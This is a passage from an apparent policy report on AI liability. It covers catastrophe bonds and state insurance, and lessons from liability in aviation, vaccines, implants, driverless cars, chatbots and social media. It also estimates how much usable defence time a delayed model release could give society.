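A catastrophe bond could bring in investors who do not normally sell insurance. They put up the full amount in advance and earn a high rate of interest unless the disaster happens. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues note that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, and that investors would know much less about the risk than the developer does.

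The most ambitious version is a state programme that Trout proposes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts' estimates of the risk. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that were more common than the other experts had predicted. To remove the temptation to understate the danger, the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

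If a $1 trillion disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1bn a year. The developer would pay for the whole risk without any court having to collect $1 trillion. But a fee for training doesn't give the developer a reason to delay release, because the developer has already paid by the time the model is ready. To give society time to build defences, the government would have to charge for each month the model was available and reduce the fee as defences improved.

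### Caps and state backing

A cap on damages reduces the incentive to wait only if the cap is lower than what the developer could otherwise pay. The table uses the first example, in which the developer has $20bn and the expected harm is $1bn a year.

| Rule | What the developer expects to pay each year |
|---|---|
| No cap and no insurance | $20m |
| $5bn cap | $5m |
| $200bn cap, no insurance | $20m |
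| $200bn cap, with compulsory cover for the $180bn it lacks | $200m |
| State backing for a fee that matches the full risk | $1bn |

State backing without a fee moves the cost to taxpayers. If the government promised to pay everything above $5bn, the developer would have the same incentive to be careful as under a $5bn cap, although victims would be much better off. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues call the American terrorism insurance programme, created after the attacks of September 2001, a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made the companies it protects less careful.

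Refusing to promise backing does not fully solve the problem, because a government would probably help the victims of a huge disaster anyway, and might rescue an important company. Developers can count on that help without paying for it. An explicit agreement at least lets the government set conditions for its backing, such as better security, a share of the premiums, or giving banks and hospitals access to a new model several months before the public.

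## What liability did to earlier technologies and to chatbots

In the 1980s and early 1990s, American makers of light aircraft and childhood vaccines, and the companies that supplied materials for medical implants, faced a surge of lawsuits, and some stopped selling. Their experience helps to test the claim that liability slows a technology down. For liability to give society time to build defences, lawsuits would also have to hold back harmful products more than harmless ones, and somebody would have to use the delay to reduce the danger.

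### Light aircraft

US manufacturers shipped about 18,000 small private and business aircraft in 1978 but only 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a study by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The industry's annual bill for claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Beech, Cessna and Piper, the three main makers of single-engine planes, put their liability costs in 1987 at $70,000 to $100,000 per aircraft built. Cessna stopped making single-engine planes in 1986, and Piper went bankrupt in 1991.

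Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which barred suits against a manufacturer more than 18 years after it had delivered the aircraft or part. One large manufacturer told GAO that its open lawsuits had fallen from around 900 in the early 1980s to about 80. Cessna reopened its single-engine production lines in 1996, and by 2000 the industry's shipments had tripled to 2,816. GAO asked six experts, three of whom worked for aviation associations, to explain the recovery. They rated the Act as the biggest cause, ahead of the strong economy and the new popularity of sharing business jets.

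There are good reasons to doubt that liability caused most of the earlier fall. Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022) points out that shipments dropped sharply from 1980, when liability insurance was still easy to get and becoming cheaper, and that the big rise in premiums came several years later. Fuel prices and a recession fit the dates better, and they also hurt other expensive hobbies. Shipments of recreational vehicles fell by 75% between 1978 and 1980, and spending on private boats by 66% between 1979 and 1982. Buyers also lost a tax credit for new planes and could choose from thousands of cheap used ones.

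The liability cost per new aircraft is also misleading, because a manufacturer's insurance covered every plane it had ever sold. Suppose a company pays $50 million a year for claims on 50,000 old planes. That cost is $10,000 per new plane if it sells 5,000 that year, but $100,000 if a recession cuts sales to 500, even though claims haven't increased. Liability probably did reduce the supply of new aircraft, especially after 1985, but nobody has shown how much of the 95% fall it explains.

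Liability did little to keep dangerous planes out of the air, because they were already flying. A manufacturer could not redesign an aircraft it had sold in 1965, and when it stopped selling new ones, pilots kept using the old ones. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) estimates that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some pilots to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The paper attributes the whole collapse in sales to liability, so its estimate probably overstates liability's effect on accidents.

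The 1994 Act also created an unusually good natural experiment, because when an aircraft turned 18 its owner lost the right to sue the manufacturer but the aircraft stayed the same. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, tracked accidents from 1982 to 2003 in a sample of 20,000 aircraft from the federal register. They compared how accidents changed after 1994 among aircraft over 18 and among younger ones, allowing for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture.

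Once owners could no longer sue, the chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from a base of 0.74% a year. Planes that turned 18 after the law had passed showed almost the same fall. When the two economists repeated the analysis as if Congress had acted in 1987, they found no effect, which suggests that the fall was not simply due to some feature of old aircraft. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes gave a fall of about 15%, but the data were too limited to rule out chance.

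Pilots seem to have become more careful. Owners kept about 5% fewer of the affected planes in active use and cut night flying, which was already uncommon, by two-thirds. In crashes that investigators blamed on the weather alone, pilots who could not sue were more likely to have worn seat belts and filed flight plans. In Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok later gave the published estimate as 13.6% and attributed it largely to modest changes in how much people flew and how they flew.

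This is evidence for Shavell's warning that compensation can make victims less careful. For AI, it applies best to deployers and users, who control a system much as a pilot controls a plane. The study is much less informative about third parties, who cannot reduce their risk the way pilots can by flying less at night.

Manufacturers and the government made little use of the years when sales were low. GAO's experts said manufacturers had raised their prices without offering important advances in safety or technology. The main government programme to modernise light aircraft began only in 1994, the year Congress limited liability.

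### Childhood vaccines

In 1982 a television documentary accused the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, known as DTP, of causing brain damage in children. The Supreme Court described what followed in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Families had filed only nine product liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but by the mid-1980s were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

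Lederle raised the price of its vaccine for private doctors from 37 cents a dose in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, of which $8 went into a reserve for lawsuits. When Lederle had production problems in late 1984, no other supplier could fill the gap, and federal health officials told doctors to postpone children's booster doses.

The suits therefore reduced the supply of a product that prevented far more harm than it caused. The vaccine often caused fevers and sometimes seizures, but it may never have caused the lasting brain damage that most of the money was for. In 2006 the neurologist Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients whose brain disease doctors had blamed on whooping cough vaccine. Eleven had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. Liability works as a price on harm only if courts can identify the cause, and in this case they probably could not.

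Japan began using a gentler whooping cough vaccine in 1981. American regulators approved it for booster doses in 1991 and for babies in 1996. By then, Congress had moved most vaccine injury claims out of the ordinary courts. Lawsuits and parents' complaints about side effects both gave manufacturers a reason to develop a safer product, and it is hard to separate their effects.

Congress used the crisis better than anyone used the one in aviation. Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, families first take their claims to a federal compensation scheme, which pays without asking whether the manufacturer was careless. A tax on each dose provides the money. When the scheme opened in 1988, the tax was $4.56 on a dose of DTP and 6 cents on the version without the whooping cough part, so it followed the risk as people then understood it. (It is now a flat 75 cents for each disease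 that a vaccine prevents.)

The Act also made doctors record and report bad reactions, and a national reporting system opened in 1990. That system is a defence because it helps health officials notice a dangerous vaccine early. Lawsuits helped bring it about by frightening Congress, which then protected manufacturers from most of the lawsuits. The time that liability gave society to build this defence was an unintended effect, and children faced a shortage of a useful vaccine in the meantime.

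### Medical implants

Vitek, a small company in Texas, made the leading artificial jaw joint of the 1980s. Surgeons began to find that the joints broke up and damaged the surrounding bone. In January 1990 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised Vitek to warn surgeons against implanting any more, and in June the company went bankrupt, facing many lawsuits. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each joint.

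*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes what happened to DuPont, which faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial. Defending them still took ten years and cost more than $40 million, though the company had earned only a few thousand dollars from selling the material to Vitek. DuPont stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, including those whose products had caused no trouble. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants frightened other suppliers at about the same time, and in one survey about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers.

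To measure the effect, Galasso and Luo searched the text of medical device patents for implants, left out jaw and breast implants, and compared the rest with other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. Foreign companies, which had better access to foreign polymers, cut their patenting much less than American ones. This suggests that patients losing confidence in implants can't alone explain the fall, since that would have hurt foreign companies too. FDA approvals of new implants also fell.

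In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they played no part in designing or making an implant. Patenting recovered four to five years later. If companies had only postponed their inventions, patenting should have risen above its usual level once suppliers returned, but it did not. Galasso and Luo estimated that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, though they did not estimate what patients gained from avoiding bad ones.

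The FDA and the lawsuits together took Vitek's harmful joint off the market, but most of the slowdown was in heart valves, pacemakers and other devices with no connection to it. Galasso and Luo think the same could happen in AI, because large suppliers serve many small start-ups that would go bankrupt if they faced a big claim. A cloud company that earned little from medical AI might refuse to host any of it after a few expensive suits.

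### Liability and research

These industries are famous because liability hit them so hard, but they are not typical of manufacturing as a whole. In 1993 the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large American manufacturers with low and high liability insurance costs. Up to a moderate level, companies with higher costs spent more on research, probably because safer designs saved them money. At very high levels, the relationship reversed. For the average company in the sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15%.

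This study compared companies at one time, not before and after a sudden change in the law, so part of the pattern may reflect the kinds of product they made. For example, a maker of complicated machines may need both more research and more insurance. But later work by Galasso and Luo supports the same conclusion. When American states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, patenting of medical devices fell, apparently because doctors had less reason to want equipment that prevented injuries.

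In a third study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo matched lawsuits against leading medical device companies with the products those companies launched. After a lawsuit, the defendant and its rivals introduced fewer new products in the same category of device. Neither group slowed down in other categories, and patenting continued. This is much closer to what supporters of buying time want, because companies kept inventing while they held back launches in the area where somebody had been hurt. However, slower launches could also delay a safer replacement for the device that caused the harm.

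Limiting liability can also speed up research. Amy Finkelstein, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied three policies that made vaccines more profitable to sell, including the 1986 compensation scheme. Galasso and Luo report that clinical trials of new vaccines rose about 2.5-fold in response. That effect would suit a lawmaker who wanted better defences against AI harms, but not one who wanted to slow a dangerous AI capability.

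### Driverless cars

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, reached a jury more than six years later. On 1 August 2025 the jurors put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Tesla owed about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. It had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, calls this the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot.

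A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal is pending (U.S. Chamber, 2026), so the company does not yet know what the crash will cost it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the business-funded Washington Legal Foundation have both asked the court to throw the verdict out. The foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible.

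The *Benavides* verdict has changed how Tesla handles lawsuits more clearly than how it sells cars. Tesla settled a case over a pedestrian's death in June 2026. In September it settled another, over a Model S that had hit a parked fire engine in California, just before a jury trial, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms are secret, so other carmakers learn little from them. Tesla had launched a robotaxi service in Texas less than six weeks before the verdict and kept expanding it afterwards.

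Regulators prompted the main changes to Autopilot. In December 2023, after an investigation by the federal road safety agency, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. It stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its marketing in California in early 2026, when the state was threatening to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars. Electrek reports that lawsuits against Tesla now seek up to $14.5 billion, and that the federal agency's latest investigation, covering 3.2 million vehicles, is one step from a forced recall. The pending claims may well make Tesla more cautious, but regulators can act sooner.

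On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Twenty-two days later, on 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Two days after that, Cruise stopped driverless service across the country.

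No court had ruled by then. Cruise later settled with the pedestrian, reportedly for at least $8 million, and paid fines for misleading federal officials. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion, and blamed the cost of expanding in a crowded market. The threat of a lawsuit may have added to the pressure in October 2023, but Cruise withdrew in 24 days because a regulator took away the permit it needed, and no equivalent permit exists for most AI models.

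The withdrawal affected one company, and Waymo kept its robotaxis on the road in San Francisco. California made some use of the experience in a 2024 law that lets police report a driverless car's traffic violations to its maker and requires companies to help emergency crews move their vehicles.

### What chatbot companies changed for minors

The closest evidence on AI liability comes from lawsuits over teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in October 2024, eight months after her son's death. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Both companies changed their products for minors soon after they were sued.

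| Change | Date | Lawsuits shortly before | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI: stricter filters for minors, and a notice after an hour's use | October 2024, within a day of the suit | Garcia | National press coverage of the death |
| Character.AI: separate model for under-18s, with parental controls to follow | December 2024 | Two families in Texas, the same week | An investigation by the Texas attorney general |
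| Character.AI: no open-ended chat for under-18s | Announced 29 October 2025, in force by 25 November | Three more families in September | A federal inquiry, a new Californian law, and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| OpenAI: parental controls | Announced 2 September 2025, launched 29 September | Raine | A warning from 44 attorneys general, and a federal inquiry |
| OpenAI: software to estimate users' ages | Announced September 2025, introduced from January 2026 | Raine, then seven more suits in November | A Senate hearing at which Garcia and Raine's father spoke |

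OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued, whereas the *Benavides* verdict took six years. Neither chatbot company waited for a court to find it liable. This supports the view that filing a lawsuit can change behaviour long before anyone pays damages.

It is harder to tell whether the fear of damages was the reason. When Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators and did not mention the lawsuits. A defendant would be unwise to say that a lawsuit showed its product was unsafe, so the company's explanation is weak evidence either way. The dates are more informative. The biggest change came a year after Garcia sued and five months after a judge let the case proceed, but only 16 days after California's governor signed the law on companion chatbots and one day after senators proposed the ban.

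Unlike OpenAI, Meta faced no lawsuit over a teenager's death linked to its chatbots. In August 2025, Reuters published internal Meta rules that had allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within about two weeks, Meta said it was training them not to discuss romance, suicide or self-harm with teenagers. Press coverage and angry senators were evidently enough to produce changes much like OpenAI's.

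The lawsuits still mattered, because they caused much of the publicity. Reporters could quote the dead teenagers' conversations partly because the parents had included them in legal complaints, and the parents then took the same material to Congress. The sums at stake probably had less influence, since OpenAI took in billions of dollars in 2025 and could have paid several large verdicts. Algorithmic liability that raised damages without producing the same publicity might therefore achieve less than these cases suggest.

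With its ban, Character.AI withdrew the risky part of its product and kept the rest. It said under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, so it gave up a small part of its business to remove what was probably its greatest legal risk. The earlier release example predicts that a company will do this when it can separate dangerous uses from harmless ones. But minors had been able to use the service for about three years before the ban, and minors who lie about their age may still get in.

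OpenAI's changes made each conversation safer without slowing the release of new models. The Raines alleged that the company had compressed months of planned safety testing into one week in 2024 so it could launch GPT-4o, the model their son used, before a rival product from Google. If that is true, the prospect of a lawsuit did not delay the release. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive said the company would relax some restrictions for adults, now that it had better tools for protecting people in distress.

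Parents and officials have used the time to build some defences. A California law, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI's or Character.AI's original designs were defective.

### The social media trials

Lawsuits over social media have got further. Kaley G.M., a 20-year-old Californian, sued four companies in 2023, saying their apps had hooked her as a child and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled in January 2026, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, to pay her $6 million, 70% of it from Meta.

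The day before, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of its platforms, and that case then moved to a second phase (Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026)). In June, the judge in Los Angeles refused to overturn the verdict against Meta and Google (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)). By mid-July, both companies were appealing (NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026)).

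Meta had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, so it took in the equivalent of its share of the $6 million roughly every eleven minutes. The number of similar claims could change its behaviour. In May the companies settled with a small school district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, which had sued over the cost of dealing with pupils' mental health. Fortune (2026) describes the suit as a test case for about 1,200 others. The companies agreed to pay $27 million, according to Bloomberg's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026). If the other districts each settled for the same amount, the total would be about $32 billion. Kentucky's attorney general, one of about three dozen suing Meta, told a judge that the state alone wanted $40 billion in penalties.

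Sums like these could make a redesign worthwhile, but it would come more than a decade after children started using the disputed features. Instagram had already put teenagers into more restricted accounts in September 2024, when it faced both lawsuits and a bill in Congress, and Australia banned under-16s from the main platforms in December 2025. Bloomberg's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* reports that some American campaigners see Congress as the surest way to get the designs changed. Liability failed here to hold back a harmful product until society was ready for it, because almost everyone who might have needed protection was using it before the first trial began.

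### Is liability just a tax on innovation?

In *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that tort law fails to make people safer. It calls tort law a "litigation tax", a phrase it borrows from the legal writer Peter Huber. It cites asbestos, small aircraft, tobacco and pesticides as cases of decades-long litigation, lost inventions and rulings that came too late to prevent harm. R Street says that lawyers and administration take 70 to 80 cents of every dollar the system costs. A study for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, itself a critic of tort lawyers, put that share at 47 cents in 2020.

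Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, makes a milder case in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Ball notes that innovative American industries often had some protection from lawsuits, as with Covid vaccines, rocket launches and most software. For catastrophic risks, Ball thinks liability gives companies only a weak incentive, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. But Ball doubts that AI developers can or should keep software's traditional protection for ever. One compromise is a safe harbour for companies that follow agreed best practices. Ball's more experimental idea is for AI systems to negotiate contracts that divide the risk of each use.

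Light aircraft are R Street's best example. Manufacturers paid more, pilots got fewer new planes, and accidents fell when owners lost the right to sue. Implants and vaccines would support its case too. But in all three industries, much of the cost fell on companies that could do little about the harm. Cessna could not change planes it had built in the 1960s, DuPont had not designed the jaw implant, and Lederle was probably paying for brain damage that its vaccine had not caused. A developer deciding whether to release a model next month can do much more to prevent harm. One that published an open-weight model three years ago is more like Cessna, since it can no longer change the copies that people are using.

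Asbestos fits R Street's argument less well. Manufacturers had evidence from the 1930s that asbestos dust was killing workers, but they kept selling asbestos. American consumption peaked in 1973, when a federal appeals court upheld strict liability for asbestos makers, and then fell steeply. New workplace and pollution rules explain part of the fall. But asbestos did far more damage in the decades before 1973, when its makers paid very little for the harm they caused, than the lawsuits did afterwards.

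R Street is right that courts are slow, as *Benavides* and the social media trials illustrate, but wrong that liability does nothing for safety. Viscusi and Moore found that moderate liability was associated with more research, and chatbot companies added protections for minors within weeks of being sued. R Street prefers transparency rules, supervised trials and industry standards. Cruise's case suggests that rules set in advance can work much faster than courts, although the rule in that case was a compulsory permit, which is heavier regulation than R Street proposes.

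These cases do not refute Ball's doubt about catastrophes. None involved a single sudden disaster that cost more than the companies responsible could pay, so they cannot show how a frontier developer would respond to that risk. Asbestos claims bankrupted Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, in 1982, but the injuries had built up over decades. The cases are better evidence about ordinary, repeated harms, where liability has sometimes improved products but has seldom kept a dangerous one off the market before people were hurt.

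| Case | Did liability reduce supply? | Did it reduce the harmful part? | Did anyone use the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light aircraft, 1978–1994 | Probably, along with fuel prices, recession and tax changes | No; old planes kept flying, and owners who could sue took less care | Very little |
| DTP vaccine, 1980s | Yes; two of three makers withdrew | Doubtful; the vaccine prevented far more harm than it caused | Yes; Congress set up compensation and reporting of bad reactions |
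| Medical implants, 1990s | Yes; patenting fell by 36% | Partly; Vitek's joint disappeared, but so did many harmless projects | Mainly to exempt suppliers |
| Tesla's Autopilot | No sign of it yet | Unclear; the main changes followed action by regulators | Regulators investigated while the cars stayed on sale |
| Cruise, 2023 | Little; a regulator suspended its permits | The suspension did, within weeks | California passed a law on driverless cars |
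| Character.AI | Yes, for minors | Probably, with help from the press, regulators and new laws | California passed a law on companion chatbots |
| OpenAI | No | Possibly, through parental controls and age checks | The same Californian law |
| Social media | No sign of it yet | Too early to tell | Australia banned under-16s; American trials continue |

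## Whether the delay gives society usable time

A delay protects people only if nobody else makes the same capability available in the meantime and somebody uses the extra months to build defences. Usable time is the part of a delay that meets both conditions.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues consider what people might do with such time in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They point out that restricting access to a capability gets harder as more developers become able to build it, and also blocks good uses. They therefore also recommend adaptation, which means reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. If criminals might use AI to attack a power grid, for example, police can deter them, engineers can fix the grid's software, and hospitals can keep generators in case an attack succeeds.

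Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, describes an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). This is the period between the first company reaching a new capability at great expense and the cost falling until almost anyone can afford it. Toner argues that governments should use this period to prepare, because preventing the capability from spreading for ever would take increasingly intrusive controls.

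### Calculating the time gained

Suppose a liability law covers the leading American companies. They would have released a dangerous capability on 1 January, but because of the law they wait D months. A developer outside the law's reach matches them m months after 1 January. The public gets the capability on whichever date comes first, so society gains at most

min(D, m)

months, meaning the smaller of the two numbers. If m is 6, a 4-month delay gains 4 months and a 12-month delay gains 6. For the second half of that year the capability is already out, although fewer people may be using it.

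The delay, D, is the shortest that any covered company chooses. If three companies have equally capable models, and one waits eight months, another waits four months and the third does not wait, society gains no time.

If every new model comes out four months late, people encounter each capability four months later than they otherwise would. The total delay stays at four months rather than growing with each model.

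The formula gives the maximum usable time, because defenders can prepare only if they know what is coming. Banks gain very little from a four-month delay if they first hear of a hacking model on the day it is released. In April 2026, Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could carry out sophisticated hacking by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company did this because it expected other models to catch up. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Their head start lasted about four months, until the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with comparable abilities, in August. This is the clearest example so far of usable time, though no liability law required Anthropic to provide it.

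### Copying from released models

A developer can copy some of a stronger model's abilities by training its own model on the stronger one's answers. This method, known as distillation, requires access to the stronger model, so delaying that model's release also delays the copy.

Suppose a foreign developer would need nine months from 1 January to build the capability alone, but only three months with a released model to copy. If the American companies release on time, the foreign version arrives at the start of April. If they wait until May, the foreign developer has nothing to copy until then and finishes in August. Society gains the full four months, because the foreign version also arrives four months later. If the American companies wait a whole year, the foreign developer builds the capability alone after nine months. An observer who saw only the on-time release might wrongly conclude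 that m is 3 and that no delay could gain more than three months.

In general, if the outsider needs n months alone or c months after a release,

m = min(n, D + c)

Outsiders catch up partly by copying models the leaders have released, so the lags measured today probably understate how long outsiders would take if the leaders held a model back. But an outsider that steals the model's parameters does not have to wait for its release. Holding back a dangerous model therefore gains society little time unless the company also guards it well.

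### How far behind the outsiders are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

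Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put the open-weight lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

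How far open models lag in a particular dangerous ability matters more than their average lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level at hacking with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores behind this comparison come from only a few tests. The gap may also be wider than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, found that the gap was almost twice as wide on private tests as on public ones.

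For hacking, m is therefore probably at least six months, and longer if outsiders depend heavily on copying. The company in the earlier release example waited 4.1 months, and all of that delay would have given society usable time. Most of a two-year delay would probably have been wasted.

Some of the outsiders are American. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. A liability law could cover American publishers of open-weight models, but a law based on sales would have to include them explicitly.

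High computing costs also keep some people from using a capability, though not for long. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1m in computing today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. Criminals who can afford only a tenth of today's price would have to wait about eleven months. Falling costs also help defenders with small budgets, but a small gang may be able to afford in two or three years a capability that only governments can afford now.

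### Delaying a model while research continues

Liability mainly delays releases, and a company can keep improving its models while it waits. Anthropic's recent experience suggests that pausing one part of the work may do little to postpone the next dangerous capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. On 30 November, he announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

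The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, modelled a six-week delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days if other research continued (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the postponement, but even a week would be only a sixth of the original delay.

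Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The delay is longer for office work, which is automated later, presumably because each model helps build the next, so lost time accumulates.

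These estimates concern when new capabilities arrive inside companies. A company that holds back a finished model for four months delays public access by that long, but it may be using the model to build a more dangerous one. Liability will discourage this only if the company's managers expect the research itself to hurt someone.

### How long defences take

Four to seven months is enough for some defences and far too short for others, as a few real timetables show.

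| Defence | What happened, or would happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Updating hospital computers | Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the WannaCry attack in May still found English hospitals without it | More than 2 months |
| A vaccine for a new virus | Scientists published the Covid virus's genome in January 2020, and British regulators authorised a vaccine in December | 11 months |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | The SAFE AI Act would start most of its measures well after becoming law | 18 months, plus the time to pass it |
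| Enforcing EU rules on general-purpose models | The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and regulators gained these powers in August 2026 | More than 5 years |
| A gentler whooping cough vaccine | Japan began using it in 1981, and American regulators approved it for babies in 1996 | 15 years |

A delay can still help if it is shorter than the time needed to build a defence. If a vaccine is due in December, delaying a dangerous biological capability from September to the following February protects people as well as a delay lasting all the years of research would. A delay of a few months is therefore most valuable when a defence is nearly ready, and least valuable when nobody has started one.

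Software repair should be the easiest case, because engineers can write many fixes in days. But defenders found 10,000 or more vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, and somebody has to repair each one. Volunteers maintain a lot of widely used software, and although a delayed release gives them more time, it doesn't add people to help with the repairs.

After a software supplier writes a fix, the update still has to reach users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that attackers with an open-weight model could take advantage of this interval. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to install, and warn that even weekly updates may be too slow. A four-month delay in releasing a hacking model would help most if suppliers spent part of that time speeding up their update process, which would also protect users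 against later models.

Biological defences depend more on physical equipment. In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Pocket testers detect it in a single breath, filters clean the air in most buildings, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine within weeks. The outbreak ends in two months. With a delay of a few months, companies that make DNA to order could update the lists they use to flag suspicious requests, but nobody could fit air filters in most of the world's schools.

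### Who pays for the defences

Many defences are public goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and the maker cannot easily exclude people who have not paid. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that liability alone does not supply them, and gives the example of AI safety research. Once one company publishes a good method, its rivals can use it for free, so each company spends less on research than the results are worth to everyone. Weil suggests prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy.

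Liability gives a developer some reason to pay for other people's defences, because fewer successful attacks mean smaller damages. Suppose a $30m programme to repair free software would reduce expected damages by $100m, spread equally over five fully liable developers. Each would save $20m, so none would pay for it alone, although together they would gain $70m. They might agree to share the cost, or a common insurer might pay, but each would prefer that the others pay. Under a negligence rule, a developer that had already taken reasonable care would not owe damages, so it would have no reason to contribute.

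The money from a successful lawsuit goes to the victims, who may need it for medical bills, so somebody else has to fund the repair programme. Governments can use taxes, but Buterin worries that experts who hand out grants will favour people they know, while public votes favour projects that are good at publicity. Favouring well-publicised projects is a serious problem for security, since an obscure component that one person maintains may support thousands of better-known programs.

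Buterin's own proposal is "deep funding", under which jurors compare two projects at a time and say which contributed more to a third. People find this easier than putting a value on one project. When participants in a well-known study were asked for a dollar value, they offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Competing AI models then extend the jurors' answers to the whole network of projects, and the organisers give most weight to the models that agree best with the jurors. Deep funding might direct existing money to neglected defences, but it does not raise more.

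### Charging the owners of hijacked equipment

Buterin's idea of making people liable when an AI takes over their equipment would get some defences built without a public fund. It would also work when the law can't reach either the developer or the criminal, because the equipment, such as a hospital's servers, is still in the country.

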